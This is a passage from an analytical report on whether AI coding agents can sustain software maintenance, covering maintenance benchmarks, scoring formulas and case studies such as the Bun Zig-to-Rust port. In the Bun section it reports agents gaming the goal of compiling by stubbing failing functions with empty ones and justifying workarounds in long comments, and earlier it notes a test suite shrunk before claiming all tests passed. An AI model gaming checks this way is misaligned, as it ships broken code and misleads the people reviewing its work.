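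The operators chose those test suites and the overall goals, set limits on the agents, and started each new phase of work. They ran each project only once. Huang, Liang and colleagues plan experiments that vary the contracts while keeping the code the same. Nobody can tell how much the contracts contribute until those experiments are run.

Test results should also be read carefully when the tests can change. In another trial, DeepSeek V4 Flash took over a compiler that a different model had written, and by the end the compiler passed all 1,820 tests in one collection. That collection had started with 1,870 tests. The project recorded its reasons for dropping the other 50, including the compiler's lack of support for certain features.

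### First-hand accounts of long projects

People who have run agents on one product for months mostly describe adding tests, rules and regular cleanup. These accounts have no comparison groups and usually come from people with something to promote, but they cover longer periods and real users.

The developer of KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing groups of servers, worked alone with two coding agents. For two weeks, the agents built features in two hours that would have taken three days. Then each fix began to break several other things, and the developer spent more time undoing changes than reviewing them.

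The developer responded by writing down the usual reasons for rejecting the agents' work. One guide covered about 90% of them, and those mistakes stopped recurring. The developer then added 32 sets of nightly tests, which together ran 91% of the code. Four months into the project, the developer was accepting about 81% of proposed changes. One unreliable test, which passed about 85% of the time, had been blocking good changes and letting weak ones through at random, and it took three days to fix.

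The article says that none of this came from a better model, but it can't rule out that a better model helped. It also can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the tests, because the developer added both within a few months. It presents the experience as proof of the author's own five-level "maturity model" for AI-assisted projects.

Lopopolo describes a larger project at OpenAI, in which a team of three engineers, later seven, began with an empty repository in August 2025 and wrote no code by hand. Five months later, Codex had produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

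Besides writing requests, the engineers decided what to build, turned users' complaints into requirements and checked the results. They also set the program's architecture early. Each area of the product has the same layers, code may depend on other layers in only one direction, and automatic checks reject anything else. Other checks limit the size of files, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to correct the problem. Lopopolo notes that teams usually put off such strict rules until they have hundreds of engineers.

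Even so, the code decayed. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, so code debt could compound. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up, and still couldn't keep pace. They then wrote their preferences into the repository as rules, such as using shared functions instead of writing new helpers. Agents now scan the code regularly for violations and propose small refactorings, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

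The team also learned to keep its standing instructions short. A single large file crowded out the task and soon filled with outdated rules. Codex now gets a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and another agent looks for documents that no longer match the code.

Lopopolo works for OpenAI, which sells Codex, and the account gives no figures for regressions or changes in code quality. Its most useful number is the fifth of the week spent on cleanup, since a company has little reason to exaggerate how much cleanup its product needs. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the architecture of a program written entirely by agents will remain over several years.

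## What would count as sustained maintenance ability

An agent has sustained maintenance ability if it can keep completing new stages of work on its own code without succeeding less often, breaking earlier behaviour or costing more. Most well-known measures of coding agents do not test this.

### Long tasks, new programs and time horizons

A single task can be long without involving any maintenance, because the agent's work ends when it submits. Length alone is now a minor obstacle on some benchmarks. Vals AI, which benchmarks many models, groups the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by how long they would take a person. All of the tasks start from code that people wrote. Claude Opus 5 solved 98% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 97% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, 90% of the 42 tasks between one and four hours, and all three that would take longer than four hours.

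Building a program once is also different from maintaining it. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) has agents rewrite the live collaboration system of Proof, a document program that kept crashing, from first principles. Two senior engineers who rewrote the same code scored 89 and 96. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and the next best model scored 63. So at least one model can rethink a program's architecture about as well as an experienced engineer when asked. But nobody adds features after the rewrite to see whether the new architecture was a good one.

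The most widely quoted measure of what agents can do is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to complete tasks that the model solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR updated its estimates in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

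A one-week horizon describes separate tasks that the model fails half the time, so it doesn't mean that an agent can maintain a program for a week. A fault in one task cannot affect the next. Even if no faults carried over, an agent that attempted four such tasks in a row would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

A good maintainer also doesn't need to be able to complete long tasks, since a program may need hundreds of small changes in a year and no large one. Even small changes are hard to sustain, because the best agent in SWE-Maintain seldom completed three in a row with everything working.

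Maintenance also involves decisions that no test can check at the time, such as whether to refactor now or later. METR's update included some similarly open-ended tasks, though none were maintenance tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

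### Following a project's history with SWE-CI

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure maintenance directly in *SWE-CI*, using 100 stretches of history from 68 Python projects. Each stretch runs from a starting commit to a target commit, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. The 233 days are calendar days, not days of work, so they aren't comparable with a time horizon.

The agent has up to 20 rounds to make the starting code pass the target's tests. In each round, one session of the model acts as an architect. It reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. Another session acts as a programmer and changes the code to meet them. The programmer may read the tests but not run them. An outside system runs them, and the next round starts from the programmer's code.

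This arrangement gives agents more help than SWE-Maintain does. If the programmer breaks an old test, the architect sees the failure in the next round and can ask for a repair.

The study, published in March 2026, covered 20 models from eight companies. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and models released in 2026 made the largest gains. But most models met all the requirements in fewer than half of the tasks. Most also got through fewer than 25% of tasks without a regression, and only two Claude Opus models got through more than 50%.

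How bad it is to complete only 25% of tasks without a regression depends on the number of rounds. If every task took 20 rounds with the same independent risk in each, a 7% chance of a regression per round would produce that rate. With five rounds, the chance per round would be 24%. Stronger models tended to finish early, so they had fewer opportunities to break anything, which may explain part of their advantage.

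Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent but smaller as the rounds went on. The evidence for this trend is weak. Frequency rose in 12 of the 20 models, and the share of tests affected fell in 11. If there were no trend and the models were independent, 12 or more would still show a rise in frequency about a quarter of the time.

### How EvoScore combines the rounds

To compare agents, Chen and colleagues first turn the number of passing tests after each round into a score, *a*. If the code passes at least as many tests as it did at the start, then:

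*a* = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) ÷ (tests passing in the target − tests passing at the start)

If the code passes fewer tests than at the start, the loss is instead divided by the number of tests that passed at the start. Suppose a project starts with 80 passing tests and the target has 100. Code that passes 90 tests scores 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, and code that passes 60 tests scores −20 ÷ 80 = −0.25.

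EvoScore is a weighted average of these scores, in which round *i* has the weight γ to the power *i*:

EvoScore = Σ γ<sup>*i*</sup>*a*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ Σ γ<sup>*i*</sup>

With γ = 1, every round counts equally. With γ = 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before. The choice can reverse a ranking, as two invented agents show:

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
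|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

For γ = 2 the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so agent A scores (1.2 + 2.0 + 3.2) ÷ 14 = 0.46 and agent B scores (0.6 + 2.0 + 4.8) ÷ 14 = 0.53. Chen and colleagues give later rounds more weight because maintainable code should stay easy to modify as the project goes on.

Raising γ moved models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen up the ranking and those from MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek down. The paper interprets this as a difference in how much each company values maintainability. But agent B would also gain from a higher γ if it were just slow to start. Over 20 rounds, γ = 2 gives half of the weight to the last round and seven-eighths to the last three, so the score mostly measures how the agent did at the end.

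EvoScore also does not reveal regressions that are offset by newly passing tests. In the project with 80 passing tests, an agent that gets ten failing tests to pass and breaks nothing scores 0.5, the same as an agent that gets 15 to pass and breaks five that passed before. The separate count of tasks without regressions is needed to tell these agents apart.

Agent A's scores are cumulative, so their fall means it lost more passing tests than it gained. Technical debt may be the cause, but the fall doesn't show that the code became harder to change, because the remaining requirements may be harder. Suppose 12 of the 20 missing tests all need the same new function, and each of the other eight needs its own awkward repair. A capable agent gains 12 tests in the first round and then progresses slowly, with several failed attempts that each risk breaking something. Chen and colleagues offer this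 explanation for the rise in regressions, and they found that agents from every company made most of their progress in the first four rounds.

The fixed target limits SWE-CI in another way. The tests for the finished version exist from the beginning, so no request goes beyond that version, and a design only has to support changes up to the target commit. SWE-CI therefore tests whether an agent can move a program toward a predetermined version without damaging it, which is only part of maintenance.

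*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) combines stages in almost the opposite way. In this benchmark, agents build a web application and then extend it through nine further requests. The main score, Grade, multiplies the accuracy on each request by the lowest accuracy on any earlier one, then averages the results. This is equivalent to assuming that a user gives up once the result of any request falls below a certain standard, and averaging over every standard from 0 to 1.

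If the invented scores above were accuracies on three separate requests, agent A's Grade would be (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.37. Agent B's would be only 0.21 because its poor start drives most users away. Agent B ranks higher under EvoScore with γ = 2, while agent A ranks clearly higher under Grade. Both rankings are defensible, so benchmark developers should publish the results of every stage, not just a single number.

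### Criteria for a maintainer

The first requirement is that the agent keeps working on its own earlier code, with requests that arrive after it has made its early decisions. If each task starts from fresh code, the test can't detect damage caused by the agent's previous changes. *SWE-Chain* (2026) describes SlopCodeBench as closer to building a repository than to maintaining a mature one that people developed. Maintaining an established project requires learning conventions that others chose, which an agent extending its own small program doesn't have to do. A convincing result would cover both extending the agent's own code and maintaining an established project.

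Every stage also needs hidden tests of both new and old behaviour. An agent tested only on new behaviour could delete an old feature to make room for the new one and still get full marks. EvoWeb adds a third kind of test, which checks whether features from different requests work together. For example, if one request adds a favourites list to a shop's website and another adds a search page, a customer might expect to be able to search the favourites. The 14 models that Nukrai and colleagues tested scored consistently lower on these combinations than on either new or old features.

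Success and cost per stage should not get worse as the work goes on. Cost matters because an agent can keep passing tests by putting in more and more effort. If the cost doubled every five stages, the twenty-first stage would cost 16 times as much as the first.

An agent's success rate may fall at later stages because those stages are harder for everyone, or because a larger program takes longer to read. Running each stage from the developers' code as well, as Pan and colleagues did, controls for both. If success falls at late stages only when the agent builds on its own code, its earlier work caused the drop.

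The sequence has to be long enough for a decline to appear. In the simple model of debt described earlier, accumulation and compounding looked almost the same after five stages but differed widely after 20. Twenty stages is a sensible minimum, whereas SWE-Maintain has three and EvoWeb has ten.

People should attempt the same sequence as the agents, because human developers also break things and slow down as a program grows. Without their results, nobody can tell whether 16% on SlopCodeBench is poor or roughly what a competent programmer would score from the same specifications. The original projects' developers aren't a fair comparison in SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone, because the tests come from their code and they would score 100% by definition.

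A baseline from one person would not be enough either. Every's two engineers differed by seven points on the same rewrite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one to three days per milestone, one developer would need roughly 100 to 300 working days to complete all 98 milestones of SWE-Milestone, so it would be more realistic to begin with three developers working through one of its seven projects.

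The last criterion is that another model or a person can take over the code. This goes beyond the definition, which concerns only the agent's own work, but anyone who relies on the program needs it. Companies replace their models several times a year, and people have to review changes and step in when an agent fails. The direct test is to have a different model and a person each attempt the next stage on both the agent's code and the developers' version, then compare the results.

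Existing measures only approximate this test. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-bench (2026) measures how often a model's solution both works and has acceptable code quality, which Snorkel calls a "tasteful" solve. In July 2026, the three leading models each produced tasteful solves on 33 tasks, but only 13 of those tasks were common to all three, so none of the models reliably wrote acceptable code on the tasks that at least one of them had solved this way.

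LibraryDesignBench comes closer to testing sustained maintenance ability because it measures how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a pass rate of 48.9%. However, using a library is easier than changing its internals.

How code looks is a poor guide to whether others can take it over. In SWE-CI, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index. Neither result shows how well a new maintainer could work with the code, and static measures like these have been poor predictors of later failures.

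### Three awkward cases

An agent that rewrites the whole program at every stage fails the third criterion, because its work per stage rises steadily as the program grows. If the program grows by 1,000 lines per stage, this agent writes 210,000 lines over 20 stages, while one that extends the existing code writes 20,000. The rewriting agent might still pass every test, old and new, and its code would never contain old workarounds. On a small program, rewriting may be a sensible way to work.

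A rewrite also risks losing behaviour that users depend on but no test covers, and reviewers can't tell which of the thousands of changed lines matter. These objections would weaken if writing code became almost free and the tests covered everything users needed. An agent that could then regenerate a large program correctly at a steady cost should pass, even if its methods were unusual.

The opposite case is an agent that breaks nothing but adds little. An agent that changes no code would have a perfect regression record in SWE-CI but an EvoScore of 0. SWE-Milestone's formula handles this case well. An agent that passes one of ten new tests and breaks nothing has 100% precision and 10% recall, so it scores only 18%.

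Such an agent fails because a maintainer has to deliver what users ask for, though how much it has to deliver is less obvious. For software that controls a medical device, a slow and careful agent may be better than a fast one that causes occasional faults. If developers in the human baseline meet the same safety standard and progress at the same pace, the agent is being careful rather than unproductive.

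The hardest case is an agent whose code only it can change. Suppose it completes 50 stages without a regression or any rise in cost, but other models and people fail on almost every change they try. Cunningham's interest would then be close to zero for this agent and very high for everyone else. The agent meets the definition of sustained maintenance ability, but the program's owner still has a serious problem, because the program becomes almost impossible to change if the supplier withdraws the model or raises its price. It therefore makes sense to report whether an agent can maintain its own code separately from whether others can maintain it.

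### How current agents measure up

Of the three main benchmarks, SlopCodeBench has the newest results. Snorkel AI's leaderboard includes models from the autumn of 2026, though not Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The strict score counts a stage only if the code passes the tests for that stage and all earlier ones:

| Model and effort setting | Strict score | Passed the stage's core tests | Cost per stage |
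|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 67.9% | $1.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 65.8% | $0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 70.9% | $3.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | $7.91 |
| GLM 5.3, extra high | 12.2% | 66.3% | $1.86 |

The highest and lowest strict scores in the table differ by only eight of the 196 stages, so the ranking means little. Spending more doesn't reliably help, since Claude Fable 5.1 cost eight times as much per stage as Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort and solved two fewer stages.

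These scores are also too low to show sustained work. SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, so an agent that passed every first stage and failed everything else would pass 36 of the 196 stages, or 18.4%. No model on the leaderboard scores that high. The much higher core-test scores indicate that the models partly handle many later requests, but they leave too many requirements unmet for the strict score to show whether they could maintain a sound program.

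The published results for SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI cover only models from early 2026 or earlier. Both studies found that newer models did better, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

The next table compares what the three benchmarks measure with the criteria:

| Criterion | SlopCodeBench | SWE-Milestone | SWE-CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on its own history | Yes, from an empty directory | Yes, on top of human code | Yes, but towards a fixed target |
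| Keeps old behaviour while adding new | Rarely: best strict score 16% | Rarely: at most 13% of milestones fully resolved | Sometimes: two models avoided all regressions in over half of tasks |
| Success and cost hold steady | No: cost per stage rose 2.2 times in the original study | No: scores fell at later milestones | Unclear: later rounds may be harder |
| People did the same sequence | No | No | No |
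| Others took over the code | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

EvoWeb better shows what a fairly recent model can do. Claude Fable 5 had the highest Grade, 0.694, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.684. An agent that scored 82% on each of the ten requests would get about the same Grade as Fable 5, so the best models deliver most of what users ask for. However, runtime errors became more frequent as the requests went on, and accuracy was lower on later requests that depended on more of the earlier ones. The benchmark runs only one test of older behaviour after each request, so it probably misses some regressions.

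BOBA provides the most favourable evidence. When agents could retry each request until their code passed the hidden tests, they did almost as well on the next request as when they started from the developers' code. Recent agents may therefore come close to meeting the first three criteria on small Python projects if they have reliable tests and can retry. However, the agents could not always produce passing code, and real maintainers seldom have complete tests for a feature before it is written.

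## Whether technical debt is the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the limit whose removal would raise useful output most. For software, useful output means changes that users want and that keep working. If agents write 40 changes a week, people can review 20, and debt spoils one in ten of those reviewed, the team gets 18 good changes a week. Removing all the debt would raise that to 20, but doubling the number of reviewers would raise it to 36, so this team's bottleneck is review.

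The claim that technical debt is what holds coding agents back needs five premises:

1. Most software work changes existing code.
2. Unattended agents add debt faster than they clear it.
3. That debt makes later changes less likely to succeed.
4. Cleaning up or rewriting the code does not cancel the debt.
5. No other limit binds first.

The first four would make debt a lasting problem, but debt is the bottleneck only if the fifth also holds. The argument is stronger if debt includes broken behaviour that agents pass on, as Pan and colleagues define it, because there is much less evidence that badly structured but working code causes harm.

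### Dex Horthy's case and the case against it

Dex Horthy is the founder and chief executive of HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for programming with agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's September 2026 profile *Dex Horthy*, he thinks agents are very good at well-defined tasks such as debugging or shipping one feature, but ruin a codebase when nobody supervises a long series of changes. Agents read the repository and imitate its patterns, so one poor decision becomes a precedent for the next. Tests catch broken behaviour, but programmers have almost nothing reliable for catching what Horthy calls "taste failures".

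For three or four months, HumanLayer ran agents on its own product with light supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The team ended up with 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, including a very complicated state machine (code that tracks which step a program is on) spread over four processes that communicated in three different ways. It eventually abandoned the whole codebase.

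Horthy also ran newer models on six SlopCodeBench problems with 30 stages in total. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed 10 stages by the strict score, and two runs of Kimi K3 passed eight and seven. An agent that passed only the first stage of each problem would have passed six. Horthy warns that the sample is too small to be conclusive.

The HumanLayer experiment is a realistic example of decay, but it had no comparison group. The team also chose not to clean up the code, so the experiment can't show whether cleaning up would have worked. Horthy has a commercial interest, since HumanLayer sells a platform that helps engineers use agents on difficult codebases while keeping control of the architecture.

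*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) makes the opposite case. Programmers long considered it a mistake to rewrite a working program, because it took years and gave users nothing new. Agents have greatly reduced the work involved, and the task suits them because the old program serves as a specification. Small repairs also take less work. If an engineer can now fix 10 to 20 minor problems in the week that one used to take, it becomes worthwhile to clear a backlog that wasn't worth clearing before.

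This argument follows from comparing principal, the time needed to replace code, with interest, the extra time the old code adds to each later change. If a replacement saves an hour per later change, and agents cut the time to write it from ten hours to one, it gives a net saving from the second change instead of the eleventh. Agents would still create debt, but the owner could remove it before the extra work added up. Better models would help further by making messy code easier to change. Engineer's Codex concedes that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour.

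### How much work is maintenance

Lehman's well-supported law of continuing change backs the first premise. The blog post *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* makes the same point about agents. Its author, who works on projects meant to last for decades, regards generating an application as only the beginning, because somebody then has to fix it, extend it and keep it stable.

The same author doesn't care about code quality in throwaway programs and finds regenerating them easier than maintaining them. As code becomes easier to produce, such programs may account for a larger share of software work.

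New code can also make up a large part of a serious codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. But new code becomes existing code as soon as someone needs to change it, so the premise holds for any program that people keep using.

### Whether debt builds up and does harm

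The second premise is well supported for agents working alone. In SWE-Milestone, these agents added regressions faster than they repaired them. The strongest counterevidence comes from systems such as EvoX Genesis, where agents with large public test suites fixed far more than they broke, so the premise depends on agents lacking such tests.

The case that technical debt is the bottleneck is also weaker for supervised teams. At OpenAI, cleanup at first took engineers a fifth of their week, and they still fell behind. Freeing all of that time would have let them do about a quarter more other work, a substantial gain but smaller than many of the speedups claimed for agents. Lopopolo reports that the team merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day over the first five months, and that this rate rose as the team grew from three engineers to seven. If debt had been the bottleneck,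 the rate should have fallen, although pull requests are a crude measure and five months is a short time.

On the third premise, the faults that agents pass on do clearly make later tasks harder, while the effect of agent-written code that works ranged from nothing measurable to a loss of about 5 points. These results apply only to agents, and people may find AI-written code harder or easier to change than agents do.

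In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment to test whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to maintain, they should have taken longer to extend it or produced worse code.

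In the first phase, participants with AI finished 30.7% faster at the median. In the second phase, the developers who took over their code did not differ significantly from those who took over code written without AI, either in completion time or in code quality as measured by CodeHealth. Further analysis suggested that any benefit from the earlier use of AI was small and very uncertain.

The experiment took place in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat, so people still decided how to structure the program. Each solution also went through only one further change. Borg and colleagues provide good evidence that AI assistance doesn't have to make code harder to maintain, but little evidence about code that agents have extended alone for months. Researchers could study such code by repeating the second phase with programs that agents had extended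 through 20 stages, and comparing the results with those for programs that people had extended through the same stages.

He and colleagues found a sign that old code limits what AI can do. When developers at the company started using AI, their pull requests rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% increase could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Older code probably contains more debt, but it also uses older technology, and the study could not separate the two. If debt is the reason, people created most of it before agents came into use.

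### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

The fourth premise has become the hardest to defend, mainly because of two large rewrites in 2026. The first was of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that is downloaded over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to translate 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust. His employer, Anthropic, benefits from this account because it bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

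The rewrite from Zig to Rust was meant to reduce memory errors in Bun. In Zig, programmers have to release memory by hand once the program has finished with it. Forgetting to do so wastes memory, and doing it twice can crash the program. Every change to Bun therefore needed extra care, which is a form of interest on technical debt. Rust can release memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

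Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. Agents then determined how long the program needed each piece of data. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448, with one agent writing each file and at least two others checking it for errors. The first complete version did not work at all. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests, with up to 64 agents running at once.

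After 11 days, every test passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged the code. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year, and that the team would never have done it by hand.

The port did remove debt. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes. In one test that built a project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. But the agents kept Bun's architecture so that the team would still recognise the code, and left most restructuring for later. They also copied an old off-by-one error in a counter.

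The port also introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One, in simplified form, was:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == index)           // Zig: runs in every version
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)   // Rust: left out of released versions
```

Both lines check a function's result, but the function also adds a file to a list. In the released Rust version, the whole line disappears, so the program never adds the file.

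Another regression began as an unfinished workaround. An agent temporarily set the size of a storage block to 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The number of file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. Neither the reviewing agents nor more than a million checks had caught the placeholder.

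Users waited much longer for a finished version than it took to translate the code. The team released it on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner merged the port (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists release dates that the team announced and missed. Lockwood objects in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) that the $165,000 excludes the test servers and all the work after the merge. The release also contained many new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues, so the rewrite explains only part of the delay.

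### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex reports that the AI cost around $120,000 and that Toub spent roughly three weeks on the work. He estimated that a whole team without agents would have needed a year or two.

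GitHub replaced one component at a time, whereas Sumner switched the whole program at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The team released 135 versions during the migration, so users tried each part soon after the agents wrote it.

GitHub promoted its Rust rewrite of the Copilot runtime as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. The rewrite made the program several times faster in GitHub's own measurements, but the company's main aim was to let other programs include Copilot directly, not to clear technical debt.

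### What made the rewrites possible

Both projects had help that agents in SlopCodeBench don't get, probably the most important being their tests. Bun's suite makes about 1.4 million checks, and its tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. The agents could also see from the failures what to fix next. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner confirmed that all the tests were still running, so no agent could have passed by deleting one.

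The old program served as the rest of the specification. An agent unsure what a function should do could read the Zig version, and a reviewing agent could compare that version with the translation. No customer requested a new feature during the translation. An agent adding a feature has no finished version to copy, and most of the damage in earlier experiments occurred during that kind of work.

Supervision mattered too. When Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours. If he had left the agents alone, they could have filled the new program with new technical debt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated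 piece of agentic engineering", which few teams could easily repeat.

Nobody has repeated either rewrite without the tests, the old code or the supervisor, so we don't know how much each contributed. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used a language model to turn 648,000 lines of OpenAI's Codex agent from Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and relied on public benchmarks as a looser guide for improving the result. Relying on benchmarks allows a much freer redesign than a line-by-line port, but benchmarks check only the behaviour that their tasks use.

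These prices are also a limited guide to the cost of fixing technical debt, because they cover translating a program, not redesigning it. Bun's port cost about 31 cents per original line. At that rate, agents could translate HumanLayer's abandoned codebase for $9,000 to $12,000, less than many companies pay an engineer for a month. But a faithful translation would reproduce its four processes and their tangled connections in another language. HumanLayer needed a better design, which someone would have had to work out.

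*Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase* (Harbaugh and Davis, 2026) describes a project closer to this problem. LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for switching software features on and off, used AI to rewrite 66,000 lines of its oldest and most feared interface code, which had accumulated more than 12 years of debt. The team budgeted six weeks and $10,000 for the AI, and allowed no disruption to customers. A company would have to compare how long similar changes take before and after such a rewrite to know whether it removes technical debt. Neither Bun nor GitHub has published that comparison.

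Older systems in banks and governments may be harder still. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the researcher Arie van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in a month. He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise many millions of lines in months. Bun's translation was faster than Microsoft's target, so speed is no longer the main obstacle. But many old systems lack a test suite like Bun's, and their owners may not know which odd behaviours their customers rely on.

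Rewriting can therefore cancel some kinds of debt in well-tested programs. It may not work where tests are poor or the design itself is wrong. A rewrite also doesn't change how quickly agents add new debt, so a team that keeps working the same way will need another one.

### Human review and understanding

Even if technical debt builds up and is hard to remove, something else may limit output first, most likely people's capacity to review and understand what agents write.

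He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone, and attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. They can't tell how much of the rest of the increase also came from AI.

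Reviewing did not keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Developers reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of the same size by the same author. He et al. conclude that human attention becomes the bottleneck when code takes little effort to write.

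In response, the company let much of the code through with only an automated review, and output kept rising. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This complicates the conclusion, because human review was a limit that the company could relax, at least for a time, without an obvious drop in quality.

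But these measures cover short periods and can't detect code that is becoming harder to maintain. By the end of the study, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, which gives some reason for concern. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new AI-written ones. If skipping review increases technical debt, the resulting maintenance problems may appear long after the study ended.

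*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but less consistent pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap. Among contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

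Bun is an example of a project where code is written faster than it is merged. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen later counted over 5,000 open pull requests in total, and quotes Sumner as saying that most now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Not all of these pull requests are useful, and automatic checks, as well as people, limit how fast they can be merged. Lockwood estimates that running the checks on the 2,475 one after another would take 86 days.

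Understanding code is a separate limit from reviewing it, because a reviewer can approve a change without knowing how it fits into the program. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* argues that nobody can properly maintain code that grows by 30,000 lines a day, and that having agents check each other doesn't solve this for critical systems. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey which found that the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for the survey. Technical debt also slows all three, so the finding doesn't show whether debt or understanding is the bigger limit.

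Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At 180%, each unit of coding activity led to less than half as many releases as before. Review, testing and technical debt could all contribute to this drop. But downloads did not rise to match either, which suggests that part of the problem is deciding what is worth building, rather than writing or reviewing code.

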